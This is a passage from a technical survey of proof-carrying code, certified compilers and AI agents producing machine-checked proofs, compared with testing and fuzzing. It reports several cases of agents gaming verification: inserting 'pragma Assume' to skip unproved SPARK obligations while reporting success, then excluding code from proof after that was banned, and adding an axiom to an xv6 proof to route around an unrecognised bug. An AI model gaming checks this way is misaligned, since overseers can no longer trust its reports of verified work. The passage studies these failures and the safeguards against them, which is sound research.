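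They then timed these filters against three other ways of keeping filters safe, using 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at their university. Checking the proof takes one to three milliseconds at the start, so the last column shows how many packets the fourth filter had to process before it had saved that much time.

| Alternative | How it protects the system | Speed compared with proof-carrying code | Packets to break even |
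|---|---|---|---|
| BSD Packet Filter | interprets the filter and checks every memory access | about 10 times slower | 1,200 |
| Modula-3 | a safe language whose compiler adds checks | slower | 10,500 |
| Software fault isolation | inserts checks into the machine code | proof-carrying filters about 25% faster | 28,000 |

The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even the longest of these periods lasted under half a minute.

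The comparison with software fault isolation is the most informative because it used the same hand-written filters with checks inserted, so the difference in running time comes from the checks. It may understate how much checking slows a filter, since the inserted checks enforced a looser rule that let a filter read the whole 2,048-byte block around a packet. The BSD filter was slow largely because the system interpreted it instead of running it directly. Modula-3's result partly reflects the difference between hand-tuned assembly and a compiler's output. Programmers also had no way to tell its compiler that packets are always at least 64 bytes long, so it kept checks for this. The proofs could use this fact from the precondition, which made those checks unnecessary.

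### Why the original scheme did not spread

None of the four filters contains a loop. A proof about a loop needs an invariant, and Necula and Lee's prover couldn't find invariants by itself, so they wrote them by hand for a 39-instruction checksum routine. The routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. But they considered invariants the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically for general machine code. They also warned that a proof can grow exponentially with the length of a program that has many conditionals in a row, although this didn't happen in any of their examples.

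A certifying compiler automates part of the work by translating source code and a proof about it together, producing machine code with its own proof. For simple policies such as memory safety, the compiler can also produce the source-level proof if the programming language is type-safe. *Open Problems With Certifying Compilation* (2005), a conference talk, pointed out that most code that needs to be trustworthy is written in C or C++, which are not type-safe, and that many useful policies go well beyond type safety.

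The idea spread in a simpler form that uses types as the evidence. Java programs are distributed as bytecode, instructions for an imaginary processor, and most of these instructions specify the types of their inputs. Before running a program, the receiving machine confirms, for example, that integer addition always gets two integers and that no instruction turns a number into a reference to someone else's data. According to Leroy's *Java bytecode verification*, the machine must still check array bounds, null references and access control at run time. The receiver also can't choose the policy, because the language fixes it.

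On small devices, Java came closer to Necula and Lee's scheme. A smart card in the early 2000s had one or two kilobytes of working memory, too little to work out the types in a program. Eva and Kristoffer Rose proposed that the producer send the types at each branch target as a certificate, which the card confirms in a single pass. Sun Microsystems used this method in a version of Java for small devices. Leroy says the certificates are about half the size of the code. He notes that checking them is only modestly faster than working out the types, which usually means examining each instruction no more than twice. The main benefit is that the card can store the certificate in slower permanent memory, because it reads the certificate without changing it. Java for ordinary computers later adopted similar type records and made them compulsory in Java 7.

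Typed assembly language carries type information down to the instructions of a real processor, so a simple algorithm can check the program without trusting its source code or compiler. But types are less flexible than formulas. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula presents the formula-based framework as easier to adapt to properties beyond type safety.

Linux now runs eBPF programs, descendants of the BSD packet filters, and checks them itself instead of requiring a proof from the producer. Its analysis is approximate, so it rejects some safe programs. In one example, a value can only be 0 or −134, and the program then tests whether it equals −136. The analysis tracks a range of possible values that includes −136, so Linux rejects the program because of an error on a path that can never run.

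A change to Linux proposed in *bpf* (Sun, 2025) would let the producer settle such cases. Linux would send out the condition it cannot establish, an untrusted solver would prove it, and a checker of about 5,000 lines inside Linux would confirm the proof. With this change, Linux could accept 403 of 512 programs it previously rejected. The proof for the −136 example has 715 steps and is 17 kilobytes, many times the size of Necula and Lee's complete packages. The largest proofs in Sun's tests were about 8 megabytes and took roughly three seconds to check.

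In *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, Fink (2026) proposes moving the whole search for a proof out of the operating system's core. An early prototype handles some programs with loops, using invariants that the producer supplies. Fink describes the shared safety policy as a central design problem. The policy has to cover every function that Linux offers to eBPF programs, and people have to update it whenever those functions change.

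### Certified and certifying compilers

A proof about source code helps little if the compiler then mistranslates the code. Besides a certifying compiler, one remedy is a certified compiler, which comes with a proof about the compiler itself. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, calls this a verified compiler. If S is a source program and C a compiled one, the two kinds guarantee different things:

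- Certified: for every S and C, if the compiler turns S into C, then C behaves as S does.
- Certifying: for each program it compiles, the compiler outputs C together with a proof that C meets a given specification.

The best-known certified compiler is CompCert, which translates a large subset of C into assembly code in 14 passes. Leroy used Rocq both to prove it correct and to write most of it. The proof guarantees correctness only when the compiler produces code, so, as Leroy points out, a useless compiler that rejected every program would also count as certified.

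The difference matters to strangers because machine code doesn't reveal which compiler produced it. To benefit from a certified compiler, a receiver has to get the source code and compile it, or trust the producer's word that the certified compiler was used. With a certifying compiler, the receiver checks the proof that comes with the code and can ignore how the compiler works. If a compiler bug produces bad code, the check fails. However, the proof covers only the specification the certifying compiler was built for, while a certified compiler preserves any property of the program's observable behaviour that someone has proved for the source.

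In principle, a certified compiler can be turned into a certifying one. If proofs are programs, as in Rocq, the compiler's correctness proof contains a function that takes a proof about the source program S and returns a proof about the compiled code C. The producer could apply this function and send the resulting proof.

### Comparison with signatures and sandboxes

Most software today comes with a digital signature instead of a proof. Necula and Lee expected signatures to be faster to check than their proofs, and much faster to generate. But a signature on code, like a signed verdict on a proof, shows only who issued it. Chlipala's *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* gives the example of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package whose new maintainer slipped in a vulnerability that appeared only in specific circumstances related to bitcoin. Checking that the package came from its official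 maintainer would not have helped.

A proof of memory safety might not have helped either, since malicious code can stay within its memory bounds. The receiver would have needed a policy about which data the package may use and where it may send that data. A signature also gives the receiver someone to hold responsible, which a proof can't do, so a receiver may reasonably ask for both.

A sandbox restricts what a program can do while it runs. This slows the program down, and Chlipala notes that a sandbox that detects misbehaviour can often only halt the program. A proof can rule out the misbehaviour before the program starts. Sandboxes also can't establish that results are correct, and they typically don't stop leaks through side channels such as timing. Leroy considers information flow essentially impossible to check at run time. Checking that a program doesn't leak secrets requires comparing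 two of its runs, and a monitor observes only one.

Sandboxes work on any program without the author's cooperation, whereas a receiver that insists on proofs has to reject any safe program that nobody has managed to prove safe. The two methods can work together. Where a proof is difficult, the producer can insert a run-time check that makes it easier. Necula and Lee did something similar when they proved that the filters with inserted checks were safe, and the proofs were about the same size as before. The spending check that runs before an AI model's payments serves the same purpose.

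Neither approach protects a system whose own functions have bugs. Leroy reports that most known attacks by Java applets, small programs that web pages download, exploited bugs in the functions Java provided, without breaking any typing rules.

### Agents that exchange skills

Chlipala suggests that AI agents could acquire skills by copying separate modules of code from other agents, much as bacteria pass genes to one another. The receiving agent would need one part to vet each skill, which Chlipala calls the Skeptic, and another to fit the skill into what the agent already has, which he calls the Archivist. With a proof checker as the Skeptic, an agent could buy skills even from competitors that have good reason to harm it. Chlipala imagines a global marketplace in which agents try different approaches and sell their best results. He also warns that a proof of the wrong specification may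 leave the buyer worse off than no proof, by creating a false sense of security.

In such a market, buyers would probably have different policies. Necula and Lee had already suggested letting the two sides negotiate, with the producer sending its own policy and the receiver accepting it if it implies the receiver's basic notion of safety. A seller could then prove a skill safe under one strict policy, and each buyer would need only a proof that this policy implies its own.

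Agents already use packages called skills, which contain written instructions for a language model and often scripts for it to run. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) argues that an agent's software should treat every skill as untrusted until someone has verified it, whatever its signature or source. Without verification, a person has to approve every irreversible action, and when there are many to approve, people start approving them without looking.

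Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, describes a "proof-carrying skill". Each skill lists the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network, and the evidence must show that no session ever involves a capability outside the list. A program analysis computes every effect the skill's scripts could have. Metere treats the language model as an adversary instead of analyzing it, and has the harness reject any request outside the list. A solver also searches for violations in short sequences of requests. With ten capabilities and eight requests, that is about 200 million sequences. When the harness starts, it rechecks the evidence without trusting the skill's producer.

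The design has been implemented and demonstrated on a sample skill, but its guarantee is weak. A skill permitted to read files and use the network could send a private file to a stranger without exceeding its permissions. Combining skills makes this more likely. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) states that two confined skills running together remain confined only to their combined capabilities. One skill that only reads files and another that only uses the network could together leak data. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) instead proposes requiring a certificate for individual actions, regardless of how the agent arrived at them.

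### Code completions that carry proofs

Accepting a function completed by an AI model is like accepting code from a stranger. Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, propose that the model supply a proof with each completion. The user picks a safety property from a list, such as "no file path contains two dots in a row", and doesn't have to write any logic. All dangerous operations, such as opening a file, go through a fixed set of functions, and the system attaches the chosen property to these functions as preconditions. The model writes code in Dafny, a verification language, and must satisfy the precondition of every dangerous function it calls. If Dafny reports an error, the model gets the message and tries again, up to five times.

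Kamran and colleagues tested this on one task, in which GPT-4 had to write a function that adds a file name to the path of a fixed folder. Its ordinary Python answer worked, but a name such as `../../etc/passwd` would lead out of the folder to a sensitive system file. With the new method, GPT-4 produced Dafny code that passed on the first attempt, for about 11 cents.

However, GPT-4 gave the new function preconditions, so instead of the function removing dangerous names, whoever calls it must first prove that the name is harmless. This works if Dafny checks the whole program, but a caller outside Dafny could still pass in any name. The user also needs more than a five-page checker, because Dafny relies on a solver to recheck the code.

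One task shows only that the method is feasible. The researchers also wrote the preconditions by hand, though they expect to automate this step. They reported that getting a language model to write Dafny was still far harder than getting it to write a mainstream language.

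## What does it cost to find a proof, and how much has AI lowered that cost?

Designing and writing seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, took about 2.2 person-years. Proving that 7,500 of its 8,700 lines of C (all but the start-up code) follow the specification took about 20 more. Klein and colleagues spent roughly nine of those person-years on general tools and libraries and 11 on seL4 itself. They expected the proof for a similar kernel to take about six person-years once the tools existed. The seL4 proof ran to 200,000 lines, including libraries and generated parts.

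CompCert, the certified C compiler, is the other common yardstick. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) divides 42,000 lines of its Rocq code into about 6,000 for the compiler, 4,000 that define what programs in its various languages mean, and 32,000 of proof. In *Verifying a compiler* (2011), Leroy put the effort by then at four person-years and 50,000 lines. By 2018 the project had grown to about 100,000 lines and six person-years, according to Portland State University's *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

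*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper on an operating system built on seL4, puts the cost of seL4 at $350 per line of code and describes that as too high for most systems. That figure is still far below the $10,000 per line that Klein and colleagues cite as a rule of thumb for high-level security certification, which gives weaker assurance.

### Where the time goes

Most of the work on seL4 went into invariants (conditions that must always hold), and the team proved more than 150 of them. For example, a thread (a running sequence of instructions) must be waiting for a reply whenever someone holds permission to reply to it. Invariants accounted for 80% of the effort in the longer of the project's two main stages, which took eight person-years.

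Every invariant has to survive every operation. With v invariants and k operations there are v × k obligations, so a system with twice as many of each has four times as many obligations. This may partly explain a pattern in the seL4 proofs. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, reports that effort grew in proportion to the length of a proof, and that the length grew with the square of the size of the statement. If a statement of size n costs cn², then splitting it into m independent parts of equal size costs

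m × c(n/m)² = cn²/m.

Ten parts would need a tenth of the work, apart from showing that they fit together.

To split a proof, someone has to think of useful lemmas, which are intermediate theorems that later proofs can cite. The seL4 team's most useful lemma was the correctness theorem itself, which let them prove security properties about the short abstract specification and transfer them to the C code. Klein et al. (2014) report that proving integrity this way took 7.4 person-months and proving confidentiality took 40.7. They estimate that a direct proof about the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years.

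Nearly half of those 40.7 months went into changing the specification and repairing earlier proofs. The effort a repair takes depends more on how many invariants the change affects than on how many lines it changes. When the seL4 team added a call that runs a short sequence of existing calls, the code took a day and the proof less than a week. Adding a new kind of single-use reply permission changed less than 5% of the code, but it broke several invariants, and the repair took about a person-year.

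### Propose, check, read the error, repair

In 2025 a researcher at Galois used Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code to formalise an old research paper in Lean. The agent wrote nearly all the code, but the researcher thinks the project probably took longer than it would have by hand. The agent occasionally got a concept wrong without causing an error in Lean, and then built on the mistake.

The systems of 2026 use the same basic loop with stronger models:

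1. The agent reads the statement and searches the project for useful definitions and lemmas.
2. It writes a proof.
3. The checker accepts the proof or returns an error.
4. The agent reads the error, fixes a detail or changes its plan, and tries again.

Failed attempts use only time and computing power, and how fast an agent succeeds depends partly on how informative the error messages are. On the command line, Rocq may report only that it found no matching expression, without showing what was left to prove. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that also receives the current goal and the available assumptions at the point of failure. When one branch of a proof fails, the system temporarily skips it so that Rocq can report errors in later branches too. The agent proved 90.3% of a sample of theorems from one Rocq benchmark and 95.8% from another.

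*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) argues that such specialised systems are unnecessary, because general programming agents now do better than the proof-search procedures people designed for Rocq. Zhou and colleagues found that general agents proved about as many theorems as RAIN, but RAIN was 48.8% cheaper than Claude Code running a DeepSeek model and 17.3% cheaper than OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4. In these benchmarks, however, people had already stated the theorems and written the surrounding project, often including the lemmas a proof needs. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent could find the invariants for a new program.

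### Security software in Ada/SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a larger test. AI agents running GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8 wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada, along with its specifications, tests and proof annotations. SPARK's tool GNATprove generates proof obligations and passes them to solvers. A human supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs. The collection has 77,700 lines and includes encryption algorithms, secure network connections and a messaging client.

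GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations. About a tenth of them concern a data structure whose code and specification a person had written. For most modules, the proofs show only that the code has no run-time errors, such as overflows or reads outside an array. The agents reached functional correctness mainly for components with simple mathematics, including the hash functions and the AES cipher.

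The claim that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less time than comparable hand verification comes from one module, FrodoKEM, a key-exchange method that should resist quantum computers. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a comparable version. The agents needed about six hours of supervision, which gives the factor of 40. Including review and preparing the agents' instructions lowers it to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative only. FrodoKEM and two other modules together took 16 hours of supervision and cost 150 euros in AI model fees.

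Some defects remained after every proof had passed. The FrodoKEM code packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Standard test values for the larger versions exposed the error. In the module for SSH, a protocol for secure remote logins, the agent swapped two inputs when computing the session keys. The connection appeared to start normally, but the first encrypted packet failed when the module communicated with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation. The specification didn't include the order of the inputs, so no proof obligation covered it. Functional proofs also can't detect secrets that leak through timing, so Philipp used separate measuring tools to look for those leaks.

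The agents also tried to get around the checks. When one couldn't prove some obligations, it inserted `pragma Assume`, a command that makes the prover accept a fact without proof, and reported success. Human review caught this, and Philipp changed the agent's instructions to forbid it. The agent then used a different setting to exclude code from proof in many places. Philipp couldn't ban that setting outright because some code, such as the code for network connections, needs it.

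### An operating-system kernel in 102 days

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. Their proof covers the compiled machine code running on a detailed model of a RISC-V computer, with several processor cores, interrupts and power failures. It implies, for example, that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors.

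The development contains 1,597,440 lines of Rocq. Tools generated 331,166 of them, such as the processor model and a copy of the compiled kernel, and agents wrote the other 1,266,274. The statement of the final theorem depends on 630 definitions in 4,627 lines, plus about 21,000 lines of the Rocq translation of the official RISC-V model. A reader has to trust these definitions, Rocq and a few supporting tools, but doesn't have to read or trust the proofs or the specifications of individual functions.

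| Project | Code verified | Lines of proof | Proof lines per line of code | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 7,500 lines of C | 165,000, without libraries | 22 | 20 person-years, including tools |
| CompCert | 6,000 lines of Rocq | 32,000 | 5 | 4 person-years by 2011, including the compiler |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.27 million written by agents | 190 | two people over 102 days |

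AI made this proof cheap to produce, but the proof is still long. The xv6 figure includes a general framework and proofs about several user programs, but the kernel alone accounts for about 725,000 lines, or 109 per line of code. If both researchers had worked full time for all 102 days, they would have spent a little over half a person-year. Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and renting computers cost extra.

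That is about 1/36 of the human time that seL4 took, but the comparison is loose. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had already helped verify file systems, and they could build on 17 years of research done since seL4. The theorems also differ, because the xv6 proof covers several cores and much hardware behaviour that the seL4 proof assumed. However, it doesn't show that the system ever produces output, whereas the seL4 team proved that every kernel call finishes.

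Repairs also required less work. The researchers updated the proof for a new version of xv6 on 26 occasions. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the longest took 12.2 hours. Most updates were mechanical changes, needed because recompiling the kernel moves addresses that appear in the proofs. Strengthening specifications was still slow, since each round of changes took about an hour and usually revealed only one more problem.

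### Specifications that people don't write one by one

Philipp's agents wrote their own specifications, so a person had to compare them with the published standards. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* shows how to avoid this manual check for one kind of task. The company had AI models translate all 1,276 statements in the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq to Lean. A correct translation must mean the same as the original, so a program called rocq-dove can generate each translation's specification from the original statement.

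rocq-dove counts a Lean translation as the same as the Rocq original only if the two are isomorphic and their parts correspond. Two data types A and B are isomorphic if there are functions from A to B and from B to A that undo each other. The parts must also correspond because any two true statements are isomorphic, so "True" would otherwise count as a translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". After a model writes a translation, a tool imports the Lean version back into Rocq, where the model must prove that it matches the original.

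The models completed 1,237 translations, or 97%, without help. Six very hard statements blocked the other 33. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that the whole job would have taken people 2.75 years, with three months for translating and two and a half years for the proofs. It calls the result a 350-fold speed-up, but nobody did the job by hand, and the 15 hours don't include building rocq-dove. The method also needs an original to compare with, which completely new software doesn't have.

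Splitting the work was essential here too. When a model had to translate a statement together with everything it depended on, each extra dependency cut the number of successes to about a third, and no attempt with more than nine dependencies succeeded. Theorem Labs instead gave the model dependencies whose translations were already proved, so it had to add only one statement.

The Rust standard library also outgrew hand-written specifications, but there conventional software solved the problem. The library has about 34,000 functions and a new release every six weeks. In November 2024 the Rust Foundation and Amazon's cloud division started a contest to prove that its code has no undefined behaviour, meaning faults such as reading outside a block of memory. Contributors wrote 725 proof harnesses by hand. A proof harness, which is unrelated to an agent's harness, is a short program that calls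 one function for a checker to analyse. Of the 725, 694 had contracts, which specify what a function requires and guarantees.

According to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026), the number of manual contracts levelled off around October 2025. The Autoharness tool then generated 16,748 harnesses, each calling a function with symbols that stand for any input. The checker verified 11,970 of them, but only 989 functions have proofs against full contracts, counting both manual and automatic work. Autoharness could cover so many functions because the rule "no undefined behaviour" applies to all of them, while a full contract must describe what one particular function does. Autoharness skipped more than 9,600 generic functions, which work on many types of data.

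### What people still did

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, most of them short instructions to finish a particular proof. The longer ones mainly concerned abstractions, which the agents were bad at inventing. For the file system, the agents wrote specifications in terms of individual disk blocks, and the specifications became too long to work with. The researchers made the agents introduce files and directories as concepts, and the agents then finished the proofs.

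People also had to notice when a theorem had become meaningless. Near the end of the xv6 project, the researchers asked an agent whether all the work was complete. It pointed to a note, in a long design document, that the theorem about surviving crashes was empty. The theorem assumed that the computer had a fresh disk after every crash.

Other projects divided the work in a similar way. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor*, Lee and Kang (2026) designed the initial specifications and invariants for a processor themselves and left most of the proofs to agents. In *Verified Implementation of the Next-gen Borrow Checking Algorithm for Rust*, Wu, Wang and Chen (2026) had an agent write machine-checked proofs from about 100 pages of proofs on paper.

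### What a failed proof means

A proof attempt can fail because the program is wrong, the specification demands too much, an invariant is too weak, or the prover ran out of time or didn't find the right steps. These failures can look identical. In Khan's budget experiment, the cap was 60 units and three calls cost 23 each. Suppose an engineer tries to prove the limit using only the invariant s ≤ 60, where s is the amount spent. A solver will find a step that breaks the invariant by raising the total to 69 when 46 units are spent and one call is unfinished.

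In the faulty program, this is a real bug, the one Khan observed. The solver can return the same example for the repaired program, but there it is a false alarm, because the repaired program reserves 31 units before each call and would have refused the third call with 46 already spent. The stronger invariant s + p ≤ 60, where p is the amount reserved, rules out the false alarm. To tell a real bug from a false alarm, an engineer has to find out whether the program can reach the state in the example, and no method can do this for every program.

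Philipp instructs the agent to classify each unproved obligation, for example as a real bug, a missing contract, a weak invariant or a limit of the prover. The agent then tries easy fixes, such as a more precise invariant, before giving the solver more time. In two cases the obligations were true but the solvers could not prove them, so the agent proved them in Isabelle.

In the xv6 project, some failed proofs revealed bugs. One proof stalled because the kernel didn't hold the necessary lock when it changed a record of which process had started another. The researchers found 11 bugs in xv6 in all. But agents also got stuck for days because the goal was too vague, and the researchers had to discard the work and start again with a more precise goal. In another case, an agent changed the kernel's code and added an axiom to get around a bug that it hadn't recognised.

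In the Rust project, 4,778 of the automatic harnesses did not verify successfully, but the project has found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability. A harness can fail, for example, because it passes an input that the function was never meant to accept.

This ambiguity matters less when attempting a proof takes little effort. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich were unsure of a specification, they asked an agent to prove it even though they expected the proof to fail. They learned from where it failed which cases the specification had missed.

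## How do proofs compare with tests?

Proving that a program meets its specification takes far longer than running it on a few thousand inputs, even when AI agents do most of the work. The benefit of this extra effort depends on what the test runs can establish. Statistical methods can determine this fairly precisely for tests that imitate real use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in real use. A tester draws n inputs at random from that use, each independently of the others, and the program handles all of them correctly. Each input had a chance of 1 − p of passing, so the chance of a clean run was

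(1 − p)ⁿ.

The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of p for which a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 or, in logarithms,

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean tests the tester can put the failure rate below 1%, and after 3,000 below 0.1%. Putting it below one in a billion takes three billion clean tests. One failure in the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

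The time needed to run three billion tests depends on the program. A function that reads dates can easily run 10,000 times a second, so it would finish in three and a half days. An agent that takes a minute to book a trip would need about 5,700 years. Running a thousand copies at once would cut that to under six years, but strictly, testing has to start over whenever someone changes the program or the AI model inside it.

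Aircraft software has the same problem. Aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure of a flight-control system about once in a billion flight hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could establish such a low rate. By the rule of three, testing would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies of the system at once would still take 34 years.

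They also considered getting around the problem by having separate teams write several versions of the program, which then vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. However, experiments had found that separate teams make some of the same mistakes. Showing that the failures are independent would take about as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly.

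Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a tester should believe after a clean run. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, then after t hours without a failure the chance of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s).

When s = t, this probability is one half, so on this evidence alone, a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of getting through a second. A tester who was already confident in the system may reach a stronger conclusion, but it would come mostly from that earlier confidence. Both arguments imply only that testing can't establish that such software is reliable enough, not that the software is unreliable.

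A proof rules out all failures within a model, but the specification, the model or the checker could still be wrong. No formula like 3/n turns that doubt into a number, so a proof doesn't supply a failure rate either.

### Rare inputs and hostile ones

The bound assumes that test inputs resemble real ones. The faulty budget code from Khan's experiment overspends when several calls overlap near the cap. If this happened on one trip in 100,000, a test of 10,000 random trips would miss the bug about 90% of the time, and the tester would then correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 0.03%.

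An attacker who knows about the bug can make the calls overlap every time, so that the program fails on every trip instead of one in 100,000. A program's failure rate depends on how people use it, so a rate measured with honest users is a poor guide to how often the program will fail with dishonest ones.

Fuzzing tests a program on very many automatically generated inputs to find cases that ordinary use seldom produces. Most modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and then make small changes to it. This finds many more bugs than sampling from real use, but the 3/n bound no longer applies because the inputs don't come from real use, so there is no simple way to convert a million runs without a failure into a failure rate.

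Fuzzers also struggle to reach faulty code that runs only when eight bytes of the input have one particular value. A random guess is right once in 2⁶⁴ attempts, which at a million attempts a second takes more than half a million years on average. Many fuzzers get past this by copying constants out of the program, but a condition that depends on a long calculation can still stop them.

Testing can amount to a proof when a function has few enough possible inputs to try them all. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer that tries ten million a second finishes in about seven minutes. A function of two 64-bit numbers has far too many inputs to test this way.

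Both kinds of testing need an oracle, which is a way to recognise a failure. The usual oracle for fuzzing is a crash, but a program that pays the wrong hotel doesn't crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks its own implicit rules, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

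In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, the company behind the lf-lean translation project, published a direct comparison of proofs and tests on real software. They proved that existing fuzz tests can never fail. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

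The libraries all take part in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software continuously. Each has one or more fuzz harnesses (again unrelated to an agent's harness). A fuzz harness is a short program that receives a string of bytes from the fuzzer and passes it to the library, for example as a file to decompress. The study covered 239 of these entry points. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the procedure, called OSS-Verify, in detail:

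1. A compiler turns the library and the fuzz harness into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design with a public formal model. For C and C++ code it also inserts "sanitizers", which are run-time checks that make the program crash when it accesses memory illegally or does something the language leaves undefined.
2. A tool combines this program with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem to prove. People write no part of it by hand.
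3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library. The tool then generates a new theorem for the repaired program, and Claude proves that instead.

In the fourth step, Claude could easily cheat by "repairing" a program by removing everything that might crash. The system therefore penalises repairs, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affects, and logs every repair for audit.

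Each theorem covers every input smaller than 64 megabytes. On all of these inputs, the program finishes normally, without an illegal memory access or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer wrote into the code). This holds for every memory layout and operating system response that the model allows. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, whereas a fuzzer running a billion inputs a second for a century would test about 3 × 10¹⁸. The 64-megabyte limit is a parameter, and raising it requires generating the theorem again and redoing the proof.

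Some of the theorems show more than the absence of crashes. Many fuzz harnesses compress data, decompress it and stop with an error if the result differs from the original. Proving that such a harness never fails also proves that the library restores the data correctly.

The proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on a Russian technology news site. A program of 18,000 instructions takes some 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof of the xv6 kernel took about 183 lines for each of its 8,725 instructions, but it covered much more than crashes. Lim and colleagues list token use, meaning the amount of text the AI model has to process and produce, among the things that must improve before verification can become as routine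 as fuzzing.

Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers seldom try because long inputs slow each run. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Fuzzers had already been running the same harnesses, so these bugs are the clearest evidence in the study that proofs can catch bugs that tests miss. A proof has to cover inputs that a fuzzer may not reach even after years of running.

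### How far the theorems reach

The theorems cover one model of one machine, and the programs are single-threaded and contain all the code they need. OpenNET lists concurrency, code loaded from separate files at run time, and misbehaving hardware among the risks outside the proofs. The program people install also differs from the one in the proofs. It usually runs on another processor and lacks the sanitizers, and it may still contain the bugs until the library's maintainers adopt Claude's repairs.

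Other researchers have begun to extend the method to more common processors. Eight days after the study was published, the security firm Zellic published a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for 64-bit x86, the processor design used in most servers and many personal computers. Leip (2026) believes this is the first proof of its kind, and notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V.

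Lim and colleagues, whose group has worked on fuzzing for a decade, object to something more basic. Programmers write fuzz harnesses to feed bytes to a library quickly. A harness therefore tends to call the library's functions in one fixed order, and a proof about it covers only that order. They illustrate this with a small invented library that reads data in pieces. Its function `read` copies a requested number of bytes, starting from the current position, and must not go past the end of the data:

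```
if length > capacity:
    length = capacity        # should be capacity - position
copy length bytes, starting at position
position = position + length
```

The fuzz harness opens the data, calls `read` once and closes it. The position is 0 when `read` runs, so the capacity and the remaining space are the same, and no input crashes the harness. But suppose an application reads 40 of 64 bytes of data, then asks for 40 more. The second request is below the capacity of 64, so the code accepts it and copies bytes 41 to 80. The last 16 of these lie beyond the end of the data and may contain a password.

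A proof about this harness would be correct but would miss the bug. Any amount of fuzzing with the same harness would miss it too, so the example counts against the choice of specification and doesn't favour tests over proofs. But people may read more into "verified" than into "fuzzed". Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technology but complains that people use "formally verified" for many different things.

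To estimate the gap, Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs are public. On average, the fuzz harnesses call 22.1% of the functions a library offers to other programs. The figure is 6.5% for cJSON, which reads a common data format, and 58% for zlib, a compression library. These percentages probably exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a harness that calls a single function may exercise most of the code behind it, and that function is often the one that handles untrusted files.

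The researchers' remedy is a harness that interprets the input as a list of instructions, such as "open, read 40 bytes, read 40 bytes, close", and skips any that break the library's rules, such as reading after closing. "This program never crashes on any input" then becomes a statement about every application that uses the library correctly. AI agents wrote such harnesses for the 29 libraries, covering 89.3% of the functions on average, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

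Lim and colleagues left the resulting theorems as a challenge for others to prove. They expect this to be harder, because each call leaves data that affects the next. The proof needs an invariant, which in the example is that the position never exceeds the capacity. The faulty code breaks this invariant, so an attempt to prove it would expose the bug.

### Where tests do better

A tester can often see that an output is wrong without having defined what counts as right. This matters for most existing software, which has no formal specification. Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython* that the popular programming language Python, for example, has a reference manual but no precise definition, and that in practice "Python" means whatever CPython, the standard program for running it, does. A developer who changes CPython can at least run old programs on the new version and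 look for differences.

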